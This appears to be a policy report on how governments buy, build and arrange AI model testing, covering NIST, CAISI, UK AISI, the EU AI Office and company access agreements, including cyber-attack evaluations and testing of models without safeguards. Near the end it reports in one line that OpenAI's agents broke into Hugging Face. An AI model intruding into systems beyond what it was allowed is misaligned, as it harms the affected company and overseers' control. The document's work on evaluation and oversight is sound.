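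Small-business research awards are open to more agencies. The first phase pays for a feasibility study and the second for a prototype, after which an agency can buy the result without another competition. Under federal guidelines, most agencies should make an award within 180 days of applications closing. Congress has to renew the programme periodically, and agencies lost the power to make new awards when its authority lapsed on 30 September 2025.

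The lead times below start and end at different points, so they give only a rough sense of speed.

| Route | Lead time | Who can compete | Intellectual property | From pilot to full purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open tender | 96 days on average in the EU in 2021 | Any qualified supplier | Set by the contract | New tender, unless the contract covers it |
| Framework or dynamic market | 6 months for the EU cloud purchase | Approved suppliers | Set by the contract | New order, if within scope |
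| UK competitive flexible procedure | Normally at least 25 days each to apply and to bid, plus assessment | Any qualified supplier, then a shortlist | Set by the contract | Possible if planned from the start |
| UK research competition | About 10 weeks to 4 months from bids closing to planned start | Open call | Usually the supplier's | Usually a separate purchase |
| EU pre-commercial procurement | Several phases, often over years | Open call, then fewer suppliers in each phase | Usually the supplier's | New competition |
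| EU innovation partnership | Several phases, often over years | Open call, then one or more partners | Set by the contract | Included if performance and cost meet the agreed limits |
| US other transaction | Target of 60 to 90 days at the Defense Innovation Unit | Often an open call | Negotiable | Possible without a new competition |
| US small-business research award | Target of 180 days after applications close | US small businesses | The company's, with rights for the government | Possible without a new competition |
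| UK direct award | 26 days from first notice to award notice in one case | One supplier | Set by the contract | No competition at either stage |

### NIST's search for a model host

On 24 February 2026, NIST began looking for a company to run open-weight models for CAISI. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a tester can run one without the developer's permission but needs enough computing power to do so.

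NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) is a "sources sought" notice, in which an agency asks companies what they can offer before deciding how to buy it. NIST wanted a company that could:

- host a new model within a few business days of its release;
- check that the model was running correctly;
- increase capacity quickly without CAISI having to reserve it in advance;
- keep no record of what CAISI typed or what the model answered.

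This is a good way to buy under uncertainty. NIST described how quickly and accurately the supplier must run any new model, so it didn't have to predict which models would appear or what they could do. The rule against keeping records also protects the tests, since a company that stored CAISI's questions could leak them to developers.

NIST planned to request quotations by the end of March and make an award by the end of June, about four months after the notice. It extended the deadline for replies by six days, to 16 March, which left about two weeks to study them and write the request. The White House had already instructed CAISI to evaluate frontier models, including open-weight ones, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, so even an award on schedule could have come 11 months after that instruction.

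It is unclear whether NIST ever made the award, as there is no obvious public record of it or of the request for quotations. But NIST had asked companies which existing government contracts they could sell through, and an order under one of those could attract little notice. NIST may also have changed its plans or found another way to run the models.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026, according to NIST. A missing or late contract therefore didn't stop all testing of open-weight models, though it may have made testing slower or more expensive.

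### Britain's Sovereign AI scheme

Sovereign AI is a British government unit that invests in the country's AI companies. In spring 2026 it asked companies for advice on a procurement scheme worth £80 million, with replies due by 16 May, according to Stotles' *Request for Information*. The scheme opened on 31 August with up to £100 million, and by December the total had reached £180 million.

The unit designed the scheme for companies that struggle to win public contracts. Suppliers don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve, and they can ask for payment upfront if cash flow would otherwise keep them out. Upfront payment could decide whether a start-up bids, because a company with a £2 million contract over 18 months would have to find about £110,000 a month if the government paid only after the work was done, as the Alignment Project normally does with its grants. Contracts range from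 £250,000 to £10 million, but most should be worth £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026).

One of the first four challenges, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is about the security and resilience of AI agents. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* asks for a way, preferably automated, to help an organisation's head of information security judge the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting. Companies can also, or instead, propose ways to reduce the risk through monitoring, controls or the design of the system around the agent. The unit prefers solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software.

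This description should stay relevant, because it starts from a decision that someone has to make and lets the supplier choose the tests. But judges will find it hard to compare a risk-scoring tool with a monitoring system. The challenge is also more useful to organisations that use agents than to UK AISI, which needs to know what the most powerful models can do before anyone uses them.

Suppliers keep the intellectual property they create, and the government planned in May to keep a right to use it. This arrangement makes sense for a method of managing risk, which becomes more useful as more organisations adopt it. It would be riskier for a set of secret test questions, which would lose their value if the supplier also sold them to AI developers. For that kind of tool, officials should pay extra for exclusive use or limit who else can buy it.

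Ministers announced the first two contracts on 2 December, 93 days after the launch, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Arondite received £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers. Doubleword received £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure at lower cost. The Alignment Project took 205 days to make its awards, though it chose 60 projects at once.

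Doubleword's contract resembles what NIST was looking for, and UK AISI could perhaps use the service for testing. But the government presented the contract as a way to make AI cheaper for the state, not as a way to test models. A host that saves money by compressing a model may slightly change how the model behaves, so a tester would need to know about any compression.

Ministers named no winner for the agent challenge. They may have needed more time to compare the varied bids, or they may have found none good enough. The next round was due to open on 7 December. The scheme shows that the British government can buy AI research in about three months, but not yet that it can buy AI safety tools that quickly.

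### The Commission's evaluation contracts

In July 2025, the European Commission opened a tender worth €9.08 million for help assessing general-purpose AI models, with bids due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Commission divided the work into six lots.

| Lot | Value | Lead contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80m | FAR.AI |
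| Cyber attacks | €2.00m | Unclear |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.80m | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | Unclear |
| Social risks, such as discrimination | €1.20m | Technopolis Group |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08m | Unclear |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists similar tasks for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how much risk is too much. They then build new tests that only the Commission can use, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for reporting the results. The AI Office can also ask for extra work, such as red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Contractors also regularly brief officials on new models and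 methods.

The Commission has in effect hired teams for three years and left many of the tests to be chosen later. It also gets useful tests early, because SecureBio will adapt ones it has already made, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones only where there are gaps. SecureBio will also compare models' scores with those of human experts so that officials can tell whether a high score is meaningful.

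Technopolis held its first meeting with the Commission in January 2026, about six months after the tender opened. On 2 February, FAR.AI announced that it would lead the first lot (FAR.AI Staff, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Suppliers had about six weeks to bid, so most of the delay came after bids closed. A shorter bidding period would have saved little time and might have kept out small organisations that needed to find partners.

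The work began about seven months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If the Commission had waited until then to open the tender and moved at the same speed, it would have had no contractors until early 2027. It isn't clear how many finished tests it had by August.

Six organisations share the first lot, which is worth €600,000 a year if the Commission spreads it evenly. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, that would pay for about two technical employees at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year each. European salaries are often lower, and SecureBio has already paid to develop some of its tests, but the budget is still too small for the contractors to run a large uplift study on every new model.

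Specialists can evidently win EU tenders. SamuelK's main complaint was that EU tenders for AI tend to go to the same consultancies and that these know the paperwork better than the technology. The first lot went to specialists in AI safety and biological threats, though FAR.AI needed two partners and three subcontractors to cover the whole job. The lot on social risks went to a consultancy, Technopolis Group, but it is working with research organisations and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

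### What speed costs

The fastest dated purchase among these examples was made without competition. On 23 April 2025, DSIT (2025) gave notice that it would pay Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, £720,000 to help produce the next International AI Safety Report. It published the award notice 26 days later (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). Mila had worked on the previous editions, and in August 2024 officials had justified an earlier direct award by saying that only Mila could supply the service, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement website.

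A new supplier might well have delayed the report. But with each direct award, Mila gains more of the experience that justifies the next one, and rivals never get the chance to show they could do the work better or more cheaply.

Competitions also cost bidders money, and these costs can be a larger share of a small contract's value. If five organisations had each spent £5,000 on a bid to review UK AISI's methods, they would have spent £25,000 in total, or 39% of the contract's £64,000 value. For UK AISI's £5 million evaluation contract, 18 bids at £20,000 each would have cost £360,000, or about 7% of its value (both bidding costs are invented). Direct awards are therefore easier to defend for small, specialised jobs than for large contracts that a government renews repeatedly.

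Established suppliers can also do well in open competitions. Arondite's software was already in use with the Royal Navy and other British forces when it won its Sovereign AI contract, and Doubleword had worked on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. These suppliers may have been the best bidders, and two British awards are too few to show a pattern. Experience with the customer is useful, but a scheme designed to help new suppliers will mostly fund existing ones if judges give that experience too much weight.

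Unpaid pilots would be a poor shortcut for buying safety tests. In 2025, the British government invited companies to build an AI agent that would help people use public services, starting with an unpaid 12-month pilot. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* noted that this limited who could take part, though paid contracts for specialists, possibly including evaluation, might follow. A large AI company can afford to work free for a year to win a national customer, but an independent evaluator usually can't.

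Auditors have found problems with both fast and slow purchasing. In 2020, Britain's National Audit Office examined the "high-priority lane" for companies that politicians and officials had recommended as suppliers of protective equipment during the pandemic. About one in ten of these companies won contracts, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. Ministers replied that hospitals urgently needed equipment in a global shortage. AI evaluation is rarely that urgent, but a minister alarmed by a new model could make the same argument for hiring a familiar company.

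Ordinary tendering doesn't guarantee competition either. The European Court of Auditors found that the share of EU procedures with only one bidder rose from about 24% in 2011 to 42% in 2021. UK AISI got 18 bids through a faster route, probably because many small firms were already on the system and the contract was worth their time. The number of willing suppliers may affect competition more than the procedure does.

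The main problem with American other transactions is that nobody knows how well they work. In September 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the Defense Department needed better data to judge their effectiveness. Defenders say the agreements bring in companies that would otherwise avoid government work, and that a failed prototype is cheaper than a failed full-scale purchase. The Defense Innovation Unit reported that about half of the prototypes it had completed by 2023 led to production contracts. That is a good rate for new technology, but because the unit often adapts products that companies already sell, the rate may overstate an experimental AI test's chances of reaching production.

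Lack of transparency is the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. Governments have good reason to keep test questions secret, but they can publish the supplier, the price, the dates and the number of bids. The British notice for UK AISI's evaluation partner includes all of these without revealing anything about the tests. Outsiders don't know whether NIST has a model host, and if it does, it could publish the same details.

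Pilots that don't lead to a purchase are harder to prevent. In one British programme for new cybersecurity products, each contract is worth up to £300,000 and lasts 12 months, after which the supplier must look for customers, according to the UK government's *Contracts for Innovation*. Sovereign AI's contracts likewise pay only for the research that precedes a full purchase. A company could build an excellent tool for testing agents and find that no department has set aside money to buy it, or that the company must first go through another six-month tender.

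Officials could reduce that risk by deciding before the pilot starts who would use the tool, how well it must work and which budget would pay for it. Where the law allows, they could also make an option to buy the tool part of the original competition. The National Cyber Security Centre is a partner in Britain's agent challenge, but the launch announcement does not commit it or any other public body to buying what the winner builds.

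## Can governments build the testing capacity themselves?

Britain and the United States have each built a testing institute, and each took between 12 and 13 months to go from announcement to first published results. Both institutes have since tested some new models within weeks of release. They have found it harder to keep experienced staff, and the White House has limited what the American institute can publish.

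### What an in-house team adds

A government with its own testers can start work without first signing a contract. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published a joint test of it seven days later. A British tender opened on the day of the release would still have been accepting bids when the test was published.

Government employees can also work with classified information. To judge whether a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, a tester needs to know which advice would work, and some of that knowledge is classified. CAISI chairs a task force on AI and national security that brings in experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and other agencies, according to slides from March (NIST, 2026). Congressman Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review powerful models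 before release, and argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But defence contractors already employ many people with clearances, so outside testers could build up cleared staff too, given time and money.

Officials with their own testers are also harder to mislead. Z.ai, another Chinese company, described the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the centre checked this claim. The centre first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly. It then used its own private test, in which models rewrite software in a different programming language.

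GLM-5.2's score was 86% of Opus 4.8's on a well-known public coding test, but only 69% on CAISI's private test, where it also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The model may have seen the public questions in training, though the two tests also measure somewhat different skills. The expertise needed to build a private test is also useful when a supplier delivers a new one, because someone in government has to notice if the questions are too easy or the answers are wrong.

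### How Britain built its institute

The British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023. Eight weeks later it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor from outside the civil service, as chair. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, and published its first test results on 20 May 2024.

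Ministers committed the money before they had a detailed plan, so Hogarth could recruit while officials were still designing the permanent body. He later wrote that the technology department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The taskforce filled gaps by working with outside organisations, including ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the security company Trail of Bits. By 2025, the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

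Ordinary civil service salaries would have made this difficult, so the institute adds an allowance for technical skills. Its 2025 job adverts offered total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000 (about $188,500 at $1.30 to the pound), and the allowance made up more than half of the pay at the top of the range. For a typical technical employee at CAISI, IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington.

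UK AISI and CAISI seem to offer fairly similar pay, but UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. One reason is that the British government has paid for more posts. UK AISI's budget is six to eight times CAISI's, depending on whether one counts CAISI's loan. Government pay may also be more competitive in London, where private employers generally offer AI researchers less than they could earn in San Francisco.

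The British government also gave the institute priority access to its national AI computing resource, which now includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer, with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Testers don't need their own machines for every model. CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its GLM-5.2 report through cloud services and had to host only the open-weight Chinese models itself, which it did on rented cloud servers. By the summer, it had therefore at least partly solved the hosting problem that NIST had turned to vendors to solve in February.

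### Hiring and keeping testers

CAISI has much less room to grow. IFP's plan adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. In those proportions, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for about 22 employees and $680,000 of computing. In March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

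Senior researchers are the hardest to recruit because companies pay them far more than the normal federal maximum. NIST can exceed that maximum for some senior scientists, and IFP recommends that it do so for team leads. H.R. 9363 would limit the number of technical experts, so a larger budget might not bring in many more senior researchers.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. A researcher might accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. They would also arrive with recent experience of how companies build models.

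Short stays waste a lot of time, though. US agencies take a little over three months on average to fill a post, and a top-secret clearance has recently taken around eight. If a post stays empty for three months between tours and each newcomer then waits eight months for clearance, a post with two-year tours has someone who can run classified tests for only 16 of every 27 months, or 59% of the time. With four-year tours, the figure rises to 78%. CAISI could reduce the delay by recruiting people who already have clearances, but few frontier AI researchers have one.

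Tours of duty also create conflicts of interest. A tester who came from OpenAI and hopes to return may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the company, while one who plans to join a rival may be too harsh. Governments can limit this by not assigning testers to their former employers' models, but a team of 22 has few experts to replace them.

Governments can bring in specialists more quickly by hosting guest researchers or borrowing staff from other institutions. CAISI has invited outside experts to apply as guest researchers as well as for federal jobs. The proposed BRIDGE AI Act would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pilot a program to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

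UK AISI has trouble keeping staff too, and has lost some to the privately funded Resolution. Philanthropists can compete with a public institute for people even when they share its aims.

The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in August 2026, and the European Commission doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. Many of the Office's specialists are contract agents, who must normally be EU citizens and can usually work for the Commission for no more than six years. The citizenship rule excludes most people who learned to test frontier models in London or San Francisco.

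The Office makes up for some of this with outside evaluation contracts, but its staff have to supervise the suppliers. If each of the six contracts needed two officials, a third of the unit would be managing suppliers, and the remaining 24 would have to cover every provider of general-purpose models in the EU.

### CAISI's leaders and its reports

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). ABC News reported in November that the head of NIST had since also served as acting director.

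The White House has also taken more direct control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By late November Cairncross was leaving his post as well, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

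The order to stop publishing, which became known in June, covered CAISI's public reports on what leading AI models can do, according to people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Republican senator Budd (2026) noted in a letter that the executive order gave this job to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

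CAISI has since published its GLM-5.2 assessment and the joint test of Kimi K3, both in July, so ABC News exaggerated in November when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt may have applied only to American models, or officials may have relaxed it.

Even the reports on Chinese models include some information about American ones. In the GLM-5.2 report, an early version of Claude Mythos completed 57% of the possible steps in a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. But CAISI doesn't appear to have published a report devoted to a new American model since June, so readers can learn how far ahead Mythos is without learning how well its safeguards work.

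The reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing information on these models' propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking scored how closely it followed Chinese Communist Party positions, but the GLM-5.2 report has no such section. The administration's own AI Action Plan had asked for this research, so the omission is odd. Staff departures and political pressure are equally plausible explanations.

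The White House completed its framework for voluntary testing of frontier models in August but has kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government tests for the right dangers, even when a company says its model has passed a review.

### How quickly results appear

The best evidence on speed comes from three Chinese models that CAISI tested in 2026, one of them with UK AISI.

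| Model | Released | Result published | Interval | What the testers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 7 days | Cyber abilities only |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 17 July or later | At least 31 days | General and cyber abilities, security and safeguards |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 1 May | 30 days at most | Abilities in five fields, and cost |

The cover of the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, only 22 days after the release, but the text includes a company valuation from 17 July. CAISI may have finished testing by 8 July and spent the following days on review. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine sets of test questions, including two that developers could not have trained on.

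*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much testers can learn in a week. They asked the model to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

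This result came out four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Once anyone can download the weights, neither the developer nor a government can withdraw the model, so a result in August would have been much less useful. The American and British governments had little control over Moonshot's decision, but they could at least warn companies about the model before its release.

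The testers gave up some breadth and certainty for this speed. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and updated it in August. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 24% on those tasks, while CAISI's own report gives it 21%. The difference doesn't change which model did better, but it suggests early scores can shift by a few points.

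UK AISI can sometimes report its findings sooner by testing a model before release. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found, but none from CAISI. Developers usually publish these reports when they release the model, so readers get the findings with almost no delay. CAISI may also have found weaknesses, since its agreements let it share results with companies in confidence.

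All this is much faster than recent government purchases, which took three to six months just to choose a supplier. Part of the difference is that the comparison leaves out the time needed to set up a testing team. An institute that takes 12 months to set up and then one month per test will deliver its fourth result after 16 months. By then, a government that runs a new four-month competition for each test will have chosen its fourth supplier. The institute gets ahead on the fifth test, or on the fourth if suppliers need a month to do the work.

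A supplier on a standing contract could probably work as fast as government staff. The EU has such contracts but hasn't published dated results that would allow a comparison. Government staff may be fast mainly because they are available before a model comes out, and a government can also pay a supplier to be available then.

Outside partners can be slow. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI to test how models handle knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. It was the first test from a partnership announced 20 months earlier, in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The partners may have started work on DualChem long after the announcement, and writing a new test takes longer than running an old one on a new model.

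Congress may soon set a legal deadline for government testing. A bill that Gottheimer introduced with a Republican colleague in November would require developers to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each one, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

Under that rule, models would in effect be approved automatically if there were too few testers to review them. If six developers each submitted four models a year (an invented figure), one team spending 30 days on each review would need almost two years to finish, so the NSA would need two teams working all year. Major updates would count too, so the real workload could be higher.

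### Can ministers silence their own testers?

CAISI's experience in 2026 is the strongest argument against relying on an in-house institute. A government that can replace the director and stop a report can hide results that embarrass it or a company it favours. A university or private evaluator that loses a government contract can usually keep publishing with other funding.

British ministers also redirected their institute in February 2025, when they changed its name from "safety" to "security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Voters may reasonably want elected ministers to choose which risks matter most, and the ministers made this choice publicly. But if a minister suppresses the result of a finished test, voters never learn what the minister chose to ignore.

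Being close to political leaders also has advantages. Some people told ABC News that moving CAISI's officials closer to the president could give the agency more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official behind the planned move cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which probably helps the institute's findings reach people who can act on them.

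The most common proposal in Washington is to establish CAISI in law. Transformer argues that H.R. 9363 would protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. That stability could also attract staff. But a law that only establishes the centre wouldn't have saved Burns's job or kept the centre publishing reports. For that, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term, limit the reasons for dismissal and specify what the centre must publish.

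The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, perhaps as a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. But a political appointee runs each of these departments, so the move would improve CAISI's technical resources more than its independence.

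Multi-year funding would mainly help with hiring. A researcher is more likely to leave a company for a two-year post if the second year is already funded. Multi-year funding would also stop a government from punishing an unwelcome report by cutting the next budget. It wouldn't have prevented the halt in June, which came from an instruction and required no change to CAISI's funding.

A duty to publish would address the problem most directly. ABC News compares AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the results. AI results need more care, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. A law could require CAISI to publish the model's name, the test dates and the main findings within, say, 60 days, and to send the sensitive details to a congressional committee. The national security exception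 would be the hard part, because the administration could use it to withhold everything. Congress could discourage this by requiring a written reason for each withheld report and publishing the number withheld each year.

Until Congress passes such a law, the best protection may be for more than one government to test the same models. UK AISI helped produce the Kimi K3 result and could have published its own if Washington had objected. This protection is weaker for American models, because UK AISI can test them before release only if the American companies agree.

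## What do governments gain and give up by working with AI companies?

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. It needs the company's help to test most leading American models before release, or to find out what those models can do without safeguards. Companies have usually helped without charging. In return, governments accept limits on what they can publish. They also rely on access that a company may be free to withdraw.

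### What each side brings

Companies have the models, the computing power to run them and many of the people who understand them. Governments have classified knowledge, such as which foreign spies are trying to steal a model. Governments can also get rival companies to share information they would otherwise keep from each other.

Some tests need both a company and a government. A company can collect its model's answers to questions about making a biological weapon, but government scientists can't give the company a classified answer key to grade them.

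*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would do most to make AI secure. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance, and public-private partnerships came sixth. One reason given is that a company under attack from a foreign state may need protection that costs more than the company can justify commercially.

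The ranking reflects what insiders want, which is weaker evidence than a record of partnerships that worked. Three of the researchers also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit if officials took the advice. RAND therefore disclosed this to reviewers with no financial stake and asked them to check the method and recommendations for bias. Governments could do the same when they fund researchers with commercial interests.

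Companies also gain credibility, since customers may trust a model more if a government has tested it. But the government doesn't control the product, so its reputation could suffer if the company advertises the test and ignores the findings.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the two partnerships "ongoing". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of CAISI's partners to five. Meta, which also builds advanced models, was not among them.

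The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Testing before release gives a company time to fix a problem before it affects the public. Later tests can cover updates to the model and new ways of getting past its safeguards.

The versions with reduced safeguards matter because testers can learn very little from a refusal about what the model knows. Suppose a model without safeguards gives useful answers to 60% of dangerous questions, and the public version gives them to 3% (invented figures). The safeguards stop 95% of the useful answers. But if someone steals the model or finds a reliable jailbreak, the relevant figure is 60%, and testers can't measure it on the public version.

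The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across government can take part and give feedback through TRAINS, CAISI's national security task force. A developer can therefore reach specialists in several agencies through CAISI, which the commerce secretary has made industry's main point of contact for this work.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. That is about two evaluations a month since the first agreements. CAISI appears to have published reports on only a few of them, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the rest were.

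UK AISI has worked closely with OpenAI. It began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, working weekly and using tools that weren't public, according to BrainAI Pro's summary of OpenAI's account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). An institute that reports a weakness and tests the fix a week later can improve a model far more than one that sends a single report at the end.

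NIST's announcement mentions no requirement for companies to submit every model, wait for the results before release or fix what the testers find. It describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary. It also mentions no requirement for CAISI to publish. The signed agreements may contain more, but based on the announcement, a company could withhold the model that most needs testing.

Companies may still feel they have little choice. The federal government is a large customer, and in 2026 it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. A developer that refused to cooperate would be taking a risk even if no law required cooperation.

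### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate process for models with advanced cyber abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of those abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, with roughly these steps:

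1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early.

The trusted partners are meant to use their head start to strengthen important computer systems. In the order, the president also told officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small hospital would gain little from early access without staff who can use it, and the order provides no new money for them. The president asked the White House budget office only to look for existing grant programmes that could support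 AI tools for finding software flaws.

The time limit matters a lot to companies. Under an original draft, the government would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). At the median rate, a model leads Epoch's index for about seven weeks, so 90 days could have been longer than a model's typical lead. Even 30 days is more than half of those seven weeks. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider building the 30 days into their release schedules.

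The order rules out a mandatory licence. But Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could still come to be expected to use the review periods, trusted partners and new clearinghouse for software flaws. For example, if federal buyers began asking whether a model had been through the process, a developer that skipped it could lose sales.

Another problem is that the NSA's director seems to have the final say on both where the threshold lies and which models cross it. The director could move the threshold after seeing a model's results, and outsiders wouldn't notice because the process is classified. The NSA also gathers intelligence partly by exploiting weaknesses in foreign computer systems, so it may want to keep quiet about a flaw that a powerful model has found.

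In the order's defence, the NSA knows more about cyber attacks than almost any other agency, the director must consult several other officials, and the Treasury and CISA share the job of developing the tests. A wrong decision also does limited harm as long as every later step is voluntary, though it would do much more if the process became a condition of doing business.

Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls a benchmark gains power over what people believe about AI progress, so they recommend independent governance. CAISI could provide some of it by running its own cyber tests and privately telling Congress when it disagrees with the NSA. But under the order, the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST.

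### The September promises

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the largest developers offered a different kind of access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the reports. The accord has no legal force, sets no penalties, and names neither the auditors nor an agency to supervise them.

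Four months before the AI Responsibility Accord, the administration had arranged for the government to examine models itself. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts that arrangement with the accord's lighter approach, which the president called "self-policing". The accord costs taxpayers very little, but companies choose and pay their own examiners.

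The signatories of the AI accord took 65 days to agree on dates. At a meeting on 3 December, they promised to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim for their board committees to have met by then. It is therefore too early to say whether the accord as a whole has worked, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already brought in evaluators.

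#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these.

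Other evaluators get less. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

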